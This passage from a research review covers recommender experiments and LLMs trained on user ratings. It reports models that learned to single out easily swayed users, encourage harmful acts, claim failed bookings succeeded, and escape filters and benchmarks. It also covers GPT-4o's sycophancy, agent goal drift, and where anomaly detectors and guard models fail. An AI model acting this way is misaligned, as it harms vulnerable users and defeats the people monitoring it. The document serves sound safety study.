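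The clearest case of auto-induced shift in these experiments is a change in whom people follow. Among X users who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm ended up following a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The accounts a user follows determine what the chronological feed contains, so Gauthier and colleagues could compare what the two groups would have seen on it. The group that had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the other group.

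People who moved from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change whom they followed. The follow list retains earlier changes, so going back to the old ranking does not bring back the old data.

### Attitudes

Effects on people's opinions are much smaller, and several are null. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site recommended either an even mix of viewpoints or three videos that agreed with the one just watched for every one that disagreed. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. Neither did a fourth experiment with sequences of increasingly extreme videos. A half-hour session gives tastes very little time to form, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out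 effects of long exposure or effects on small vulnerable groups.

Kalra's treatment lasted longer, and her survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes. The survey was precise enough to rule out changes of around 5 percentage points. This is evidence against large effects, but the shifts that Gauthier and colleagues found on X were about that size. People who switched to the algorithm there were 4.7 points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. The effect on a combined index of attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). There was no change in partisanship or in affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and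 towards the other one.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. This affects how to interpret the older null results from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which also took an algorithm away from people who had been using it. If the algorithm's effect persists, for instance through whom people follow, removing it won't reveal that effect. Kalra's experiment has the same limit, because her treated users had already spent time with the personalised feed. The results therefore don't show what their tastes would have been had it never run.

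The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the size of the full sample suggests, because only about 1,200 of the participants on X began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. The results held when the sample was reweighted to match the two groups on such traits, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

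Stray and colleagues tried to improve attitudes. Their five ranking algorithms, pooled, reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The difference in warmth towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side. The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

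With ten main outcomes and a 5% threshold, at least one would pass by luck about 40% of the time if the outcomes were independent and nothing had any effect, so the polarisation result would be weak on its own. It gains some support because all five recipes pointed in the same direction and a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a reduction of 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues think their figure understates what a platform could do, since they couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

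The field evidence suggests that ranking can shift some attitudes slightly over weeks or months. It gives little support to the outcome of Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which a recommender moves a whole population toward similar tastes. But political attitudes are only one kind of preference, and the surveys barely cover what people enjoy watching or reading, which affects a recommender's score most directly.

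### Which results bear on an incentive

All four experiments measure influence, but none shows whether the shift in preferences itself raised the score. The 35% fall in usage that Kalra found shows that TipTop has a strong reason to personalise its feed. It would have that reason even if tastes never changed. On X, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it and also shifted their opinions, but posts in the algorithmic feed already had almost five times as many likes, which alone could explain the extra engagement.

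Stray and colleagues' figures on time spent are slightly more relevant. If polarised users were worth more to every platform, feeds that reduce polarisation should have reduced active time on all of them. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes may reflect how appealing the rearranged posts were on the day rather than any change in the people reading them.

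*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to varying the objective itself. It reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and a reward for engagement together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. However, the experiment ranked content by popularity and did not involve a learner that plans over a user's later visits.

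Carroll and colleagues' comparison between myopic and long-term training still lacks a field version. A platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on the next click or to one trained on engagement over months, then show both groups the same feed after half a year. If users from the long-term group clicked more, or more predictably, on identical content, the change in them would itself benefit the platform. If only their tastes differed, the recommender would have influenced them without a demonstrated gain for the platform. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta, among others, have already worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation and achieved significant performance gains, so the long-term half of the experiment would not require new technology.

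## Language models and agents that act on people and on their own context

Developers can train a language model on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, much as platforms train recommenders on clicks. But a bad reply can earn a good rating, for instance by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. Over time, the model's replies can also change its users, and so change the ratings it is trained on. Language models that work as agents can also change their own inputs because they read what they have already written at every step, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

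### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users, the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The users were simulated by language models. One model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and others predicted how the user in each situation would rate a reply.

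They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Scenario | What the user brings | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of a tool error the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
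| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because new behaviour could arise in their training only through random variation in the model's replies, and the original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

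In all four scenarios the incentive to behave badly was present, revealed and pursued, but only some of them involve auto-induced distributional shift. Therapy talk and political questions each consist of one reply and one rating. The next user comes from the same pool whatever the model wrote, so the model exploits a weakness that users already have and doesn't change anybody. In action advice, the model's first reply affects what the user does, and the user's experience then improves the later ratings, so the model gains by changing the user's state. Booking contains both kinds of behaviour. A false report of success exploits the fact that the user can't see the error, while raising doubts about the weather in New York changes what the user wants.

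Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for action advice is unrealistic, because the simulated users who take the harmful step have a good experience.

Conversations ran for only one or two replies, so training optimized for little beyond immediate ratings. This did not prevent harm, because a rating given right after a reply can already reward flattery. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant further increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

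### Finding the users who are easily swayed

Most people who tell a chatbot about a drug problem probably don't want encouragement to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy scenario with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users' backgrounds suggested independence, and they rewarded sound advice.

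Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Two users with almost identical stories could get opposite advice if only one had the character traits of a gameable user. The effect persisted when the background didn't describe the user as gullible.

An invented example shows why the other 98% of ratings don't prevent this. Suppose gameable users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to sound advice 30% of the time, while for other users the rates are 10% and 70%.

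| Policy | Replies with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2%, sound advice for the rest | 70.4% |

A model that couldn't tell users apart would get far better ratings by giving sound advice, but one that can tell them apart can exploit the minority without lowering its ratings from the majority. This raises its average rating by 1.2 percentage points, which an operator would probably welcome as a small improvement.

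Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations with its users has much more information about them.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

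The second was a filter, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed those where the chatbot behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to notice, because a user with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, while one who decided to stay at home may never learn that the tool had failed.

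The filter fell short for two reasons. In therapy talk and political questions, it detected most of the harmful conversations, so the model trained mainly on borderline ones but still learned to behave harmfully. In booking and action advice, the filter often missed the harmful behaviour because it was subtle.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, often barely moved. When only 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A benchmark can't trigger behaviour that the model shows only to a kind of user the benchmark doesn't include. Mixing in safety data made the problem harder to detect, because it improved the benchmark scores without removing the behaviour in therapy talk.

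Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% of its users gameable to reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when the user's story made that hard to argue, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. Openly harmful motives were rare. These passages are weak evidence of intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. But they suggest that a monitor checking the reasoning for bad motives would miss most cases.

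The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of real users. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that finds and exploits easily swayed people, but not how many such people there are. Real conversations may also contain fainter cues than backgrounds written to signal a character trait. Williams and colleagues argue that their case needs only a small minority of users who judge responses poorly. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general concern about training on feedback that a model can influence, but it doesn't show that models use information about individuals to target them.

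### Preferences as part of the state

A simulated user in these experiments rates a reply within one short conversation. Over months, a person may come to like how a chatbot has changed them, and it's then unclear whether their earlier or later judgment should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this question with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

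An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities for the next state, and a reward for each step. A DR-MDP adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world:

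T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to state s′ and cognitive state θ′

Each version θ of a person has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can be good according to one version and terrible according to another. A system influences the person if θ changes differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

The main example has one user and two actions. The system can show the user conspiracy theories, which turns them into a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns them to their ordinary self. The rewards are:

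| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the ordinary self | −100 | 10 |
| Judged by the believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the user's satisfaction as they feel it at each step, and the user starts out ordinary. Showing conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one:

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
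|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to make the user a believer. The paper proves a general version for irreversible changes between two reward functions. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be otherwise, a system that maximises satisfaction at each step has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

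But a longer horizon doesn't always make influence more attractive. Clickbait earns a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight ways to decide whose judgment counts. Each either permits influence the person may not want or rules out influence that would help.

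| Notion | Whose judgment of each step counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Makes the user a believer from three steps on |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Makes the user a believer even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Keeps a believer a believer, and can still change people |
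| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Can't help anyone improve on their natural course, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no weight on later steps | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
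| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has picked | Somebody has to pick, and the system can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive of the eight notions. If the system shows the conspiracy theories once, the user becomes a believer and, looking back, values that step at 100. If it does nothing, the user remains ordinary and values that step at 10. The paper compares this notion to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A thumbs-up also comes after the reply has affected the user, which helps explain why single-reply conversations were enough to produce flattery in the experiments of Williams and colleagues.

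Judging by the person's initial preferences seems safer because the system then gains nothing from changing those preferences for their own sake, but it can still change them as a means. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he led it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he values each step at −10. The natural-shift notion leads to the same mistake, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. The privileged notion does too, if the version of him somebody picks is the one with the ambition.

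Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid such outcomes by forbidding many actions. In the conspiracy example, both lead the system to do nothing, which seems right. But the paper also has a closely matching example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired user to exercise. The tired user values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energetic, the same user values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Under ParetoUD the trainer never nudges, because even one nudge in three steps would score −80 by the tired user's values, compared with 30 for no nudges.

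The numbers are the same in both examples, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge but the recommender should not push conspiracy theories can't get both results from such a rule.

One could object that the numbers are incomplete because they leave out how the user would feel, on reflection, about being influenced. The user might be glad to have a trainer who nudges them and horrified by a feed that changes their beliefs, and a better model would record that difference. The paper accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect all the relevant information, since current methods of learning rewards mix preferences with moods and biases. It also concedes that its formalism can't directly express wishes about being influenced, which are the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin want recommenders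 to learn. The twin examples therefore show that a rule must take into account the kind of change as well as how satisfied each version of the person would be, but they don't prove that no good rule exists.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to try to limit the damage, and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

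The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies.

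OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. A more agreeable model would tend to score well on these measures, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model was too agreeable.

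The episode shows that an incentive to please users can affect a widely used product when its developer trains on ratings and then relies on similar ratings to approve the result. It doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison that separates them. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o learned to single out susceptible people, as the model did in the simulated therapy sessions. OpenAI observed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

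There is also no evidence here that the model gained by changing its users. A chatbot that fuelled someone's anger might well have influenced how they wrote the next day, but OpenAI published no measurements of users before and after the update. A reply can earn a thumbs-up for agreeing with a person without changing them, and the incentive this episode points to is to please people as they are.

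In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This could reduce flattery that users soon tire of, just as longer horizons discourage clickbait. But the conspiracy example suggests a risk, because a model that maximises long-term satisfaction can also gain by making its users easier to satisfy. OpenAI's later plans to test for sycophancy, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when ratings are good, don't carry this risk.

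### An agent's own record

Agents produce much of their own input. Before each step, the model reads its context, which contains its instructions, its earlier outputs and the results of its actions. It may also read notes or files it changed earlier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes how one invented fact can lead to a wrong tool call that affects later steps, and how memory can carry bad information from one session to the next.

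This usually happens without any incentive. The model isn't being trained during the task, so it can't learn along the way that changing the record would earn it more reward. If the task goes wrong, the likely cause is accumulated error, as with the drifting car, although habits from earlier training may also contribute.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, attributes part of the problem to the same loop. One needlessly long reply sets a precedent for the next, and the habit can spread through conversation history or shared memory. Rath reports that across 847 workflows, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and that systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

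Rath simulated the workflows, the agents' behaviour and the labels that marked answers as correct, so none of these figures come from real agents. The paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, but these were also simulated.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Rath's stability index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and the 400th, a total of 0.54 over those 200 interactions. But the fastest-declining component of the index lost 46% over 500 interactions, and an average can't fall further than its fastest-falling component. Perhaps the figures describe different sets of workflows. Either way, they reflect the assumptions of a simulation and don't show how often real agents drift.

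### Inherited goal drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested actual language models in an artificial setting. Each model managed a fictional investment fund in a simulation that Arike and colleagues built in 2025. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, gave the model the goal of either maximising profit or minimising emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. News reports and messages from stakeholders pushed the model towards the other goal.

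Menon and colleagues measured drift at each step from the fund's holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

A fund entirely in the right stocks scores 0, and one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Unspent money also raises the score, so a fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% unspent scores 0.1. The score depends on current holdings, so a model can return to 0 by selling the wrong stocks.

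They tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, and several models from 2025. When the models ran the fund for 30 steps with the goal of maximising profit, only GPT-4o-mini drifted. The newer models' drift stayed at or very near 0 despite the pressure.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a 30-step record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 steps with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse, though they had been steady on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they reasoned at length before acting. They typically identified the right goal but struggled to get the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

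In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions for the first 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps, and another model took over for the last 10. Here only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a drift of 0. Most of the others recognised the current goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. The models that took over inherited the fund's holdings as well as the text record, so even one that understood its goal perfectly had to undo earlier purchases.

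The bad record is an exogenous shift for the model that takes over, because another model wrote it, but an auto-induced shift for the operator, whose own system produced it before the switch. The takeover tests therefore measure how strongly a bad record influences a model that inherits it, not whether the newer models would create such a record themselves. The 30-step runs suggest that in this setting they usually wouldn't. Menon and colleagues also took the record for the first takeover test from a single run of GPT-4o-mini, so another record might have had a stronger or weaker influence.

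### Continuing one's own record

In one test that did use a model's own record, each model maximised profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed the goal in the system prompt, unannounced, to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while the version of Claude that reasoned at length usually switched.

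Here the model's past outputs influenced its present behaviour, but no error had accumulated, since the record matched the goal in force when the model wrote it. A model that kept pursuing the old goal may have missed the new instruction, or may have given more weight to 15 steps of consistent behaviour. Menon and colleagues expected models to be especially prone to follow their own messages, because earlier research had found that models can favour text they wrote themselves. The test can't show whether they are, because it has no matching run in which a model continues another model's record under the same change of goal.

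Obedience to the system prompt did not reliably predict which models would resist a bad record. Menon and colleagues tested obedience with a user message that directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it readily inherited drift, while Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always obeyed the user and yet adapted well when the system prompt changed. Unclear instructions explained part of the drift in some models. GPT-5-mini, for example, drifted when the prompt left out the requirement to use the whole budget, including stocks the agent already held, but kept to the goal once that requirement was included.

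How much a bad record affects a model also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered a queue of emergency patients and had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue pushed them to treat the sickest first. Drift was the share of all patient pairs in the wrong order. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, most models recovered fully, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, where the agent has more tools and possible actions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when working from a record they had written entirely themselves, held to their goal less well in the emergency room than in the fund, so a model that keeps to its goal in one task may still drift in another.

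## How input monitors work and whether they can tell who caused a shift

In the simulated investment fund, the experimenters could measure an agent's drift because they had set its goal. The operator of a deployed system usually has only a record of the system's inputs and actions. An input anomaly detector searches that record for data that don't resemble the reference data. Some detectors do this very well, but the same unusual input could come from any of several causes, and a more sensitive detector does not help tell them apart.

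### From a score to an alarm

Detectors can score an input's difference from the reference data in several ways. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight detectors for systems that act. Most rely on one of these scores:

| Score | What the detector computes | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the input lies from the reference average, allowing for how the readings vary together | Reference data that don't form a single rounded cloud |
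| Density | How thinly the reference data cover the area around the input | Inputs with many features |
| Reconstruction error | How badly a network that has learned to compress and restore reference inputs restores this one | Unusual inputs that the network restores well anyway |
| Model uncertainty | How much several models of the same thing disagree | Cases where all the models agree and are wrong |
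| Next-state error | How far the state after an action lies from the state a model predicted | Worlds whose responses are hard to model |

The usual distance score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a good driver steers right whenever the car is left of centre, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.8 in the reference data. A car that is two standard deviations left of centre and steering two standard deviations to the right scores 4.4. If it is equally far left but steering left by the same amount, it scores 40, although each reading on its own is no more unusual than before.

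An input monitor can rely on the acting system's own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) gave an agent ten output layers that each predict future reward, and used the variance of the predictions as the score. Training brings the ten predictions closer together in situations the agent has met, so high variance suggests an unfamiliar situation. The score reliably separated familiar from unfamiliar situations, and its accuracy rose as the test environment differed more from training. Estimating uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network takes less computation, but it failed to separate them.

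Sedlmeier and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the average score in training plus one standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar situations would set off the alarm. A stricter and more common choice is the 95th percentile of the scores on clean data, which wrongly flags about 5% of clean inputs, or about 25 in an episode of 500 steps. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar situations.

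To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which here measures how well the scores rank abnormal inputs above normal ones. Even a high AUC can hide an unpleasant trade. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments:

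| Detector | AUC | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of abnormal ones |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own detector | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| Next-state error (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% |
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 0.827 | 38.5% |
| Density | 0.715 | 60.8% |

These figures come from a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal steps, but abnormal inputs are usually rare in deployment. If one input in 1,000 were abnormal, the best of these detectors, set to catch 95% of abnormal inputs, would raise about 12,900 alarms per 100,000 inputs, of which 95 would be real.

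### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is known in advance. Suppose an operator scores 999 clean inputs and sets the threshold at the 950th smallest score. If a new clean input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. Fifty of those ranks are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, even one that can't detect shifts.

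The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new clean input and the calibration inputs could swap places without changing any probabilities. It does not limit how often the monitor misses abnormal inputs, because the calibration data contain none.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee a detection rate in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector scores transitions, which are pairs of a state and the state that follows it. They sort the scores of clean transitions, set the threshold so that a fraction δ of them lies below it, and state that the detector will catch abnormal transitions at a rate of 1 − δ.

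The detection guarantee holds only if abnormal transitions tend to score at least as high as clean ones. In that case, with δ at 0.05, a single model would flag at least 95% of abnormal transitions, but also 95% of clean ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they use five models and raise an alarm only when all five scores pass the threshold. If the scores were independent, this would still flag 77% of clean transitions and would lower the guaranteed detection rate to 77%.

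When a system changes its own data, new inputs may not be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a recommender slowly gets its readers interested in gardening. The calibration inputs predate this change, so the alarm rate rises above 5% even though each reader is behaving normally. Recalibrating on last month's data would bring the rate back to 5%, but only because the monitor would then count the readers' new interest as normal.

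### Rarely seen states and changed dynamics

An agent can run into unfamiliar conditions in two ways, which call for different scores. It may reach a state it rarely saw in training, as when a lunar lander falls much faster than usual. Or the states may be familiar but the world responds differently to the agent's actions, for instance because gravity has changed.

Prashant and colleagues wanted one detector for both. They trained networks to reconstruct the next state given the current one. Reconstruction is poor if the agent rarely made that transition in training, and also if the transition is common in the new environment but wasn't in the old one. For each of four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with altered physics and 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions. The AUCs for the lunar lander were:

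| Detector | Rarely seen states | Altered physics | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition reconstruction (new) | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| Next-state error (PEDM) | not tested | 0.632 | 0.663 |
| Time-series features (DEXTER) | not tested | 0.581 | 0.733 |
| Value uncertainty (Sedlmeier's method) | 0.850 | 0.583 | not tested |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 17%, which is the relative gain in AUC on the lander, averaged over the two kinds of alteration, from PEDM's 0.648 to 0.762. The gain over DEXTER, which did slightly better than PEDM there, is 16%. On a simulated four-legged robot, the gain is 2%.

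At detecting rarely seen states, the new method was barely better than value uncertainty on the lander and worse on a pendulum task (0.797 against 0.823). But uncertainty detects changed dynamics poorly, because an agent can be confident about a familiar-looking state whose consequences have changed. On the four-legged robot with altered physics, value uncertainty had an AUC of 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

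For auto-induced shift, rarely seen states matter most. A car that drifts toward the edge of the road obeys the same physics as before, so a detector that scores only next-state errors may not flag any single step. The later paper by Mittag and colleagues includes a detector meant to catch such cases, which scores how unusual each combination of state and action is. On its own, it ranked tenth of fifteen, and adding it to the best detector didn't raise the AUC.

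That result is weak evidence about systems that steer themselves into unfamiliar situations. The main comparison used four faults that the experimenters injected: noisy sensors, sensor dropout, a sudden jump in the readings, and a stuck actuator. All of them disturb individual transitions, so a transition detector had a signal to detect. None of the tests involved an agent that used working equipment to move gradually into unfamiliar situations.

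The closest thing to it in these tests is a gradual fault, in which the effect of each action grows over 200 steps. In the original benchmark, which used a single trained lander, next-state error was the best detector for this fault, with an AUC of 0.869. The later paper averaged over ten trained landers and five strengths of the fault, and the best AUC was 0.729. Delayed observations are also hard to detect, because each reading is ordinary but out of date. The best AUC for them in the original benchmark was 0.697.

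### Scores that drift when nothing is wrong

A common way to test a detector is to introduce a fault partway through an episode and check whether its scores rise afterward. This test is unreliable because scores can also rise without a fault. A learned model's errors often grow later in an episode, for example when a lander nears the ground and its legs touch down.

In an episode of 500 steps with a fault at step 167, the usual test compares the scores after step 167 with those before it. Mittag and colleagues instead also run each episode without the fault, using the same random seed, and compare the scores of the two runs at step 300. Any changes that normally occur in the scores by then affect both runs equally.

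To measure the problem, the paper labelled every step after the usual onset as abnormal in completely clean episodes. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and the paper's own, significantly separated these "abnormal" steps from the rest. The error can be large. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUC of 0.90 on the lander in the usual test, but only 0.54 against clean twins, barely better than chance.

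The flawed test also made design choices look better than they were. In a pilot with one trained agent, a detector that took the agent's action into account beat one that didn't by 0.09. With clean twins and ten agents, the advantage shrank to 0.01. The paper's central idea was to compare how well a model predicts a transition forwards and backwards in time, but a control that only predicted forwards had a statistically indistinguishable AUC and raised its alarms slightly sooner. The paper therefore recommends the simpler, forward-only version.

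Part of the remedy can also be used in deployment. A detector can compare each step's score with the clean scores typical of that step, instead of with one average for the whole episode. Mittag and colleagues found that this raised the AUC by 0.009. But it requires episodes that start afresh and follow roughly the same course, which a news site doesn't have. If the site's operators compare this month's scores with those from launch, they can't tell from the scores alone whether a rise comes from the recommender, the season or a growing audience.

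### Monitors for language models

Language models are also difficult to monitor because how unusual a conversation looks may not indicate whether it is harmful. The standard monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models detect kinds of misbehaviour that their training didn't cover, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

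Existing guard models were trained on too many known failures for a fair test. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded certain failures. They then tested the models on seven sets of these failures, including jailbreaks, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and lies about tool use.

In one of their examples, every tool call in the training data succeeds, and the guard model learns that conversations with tool calls are safe. At test time a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels the conversation safe, while an anomaly detector flags the error message as unfamiliar. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

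Feng and colleagues set thresholds so that a monitor flags only a small share of familiar, safe conversations. At those thresholds, the guard model alone caught 39% of the misbehaviour on average. Adding two anomaly scores raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than they got from a guard model 20 times as large. The scores were the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activations and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a model.

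Three of the test sets pair ordinary prompts with bad replies. In the sycophancy set, for instance, the user's messages resemble the training data and only the assistant's final answer is sycophantic. A monitor that read only the inputs would have nothing to detect. It would detect the effect later if users responded by changing how they wrote.

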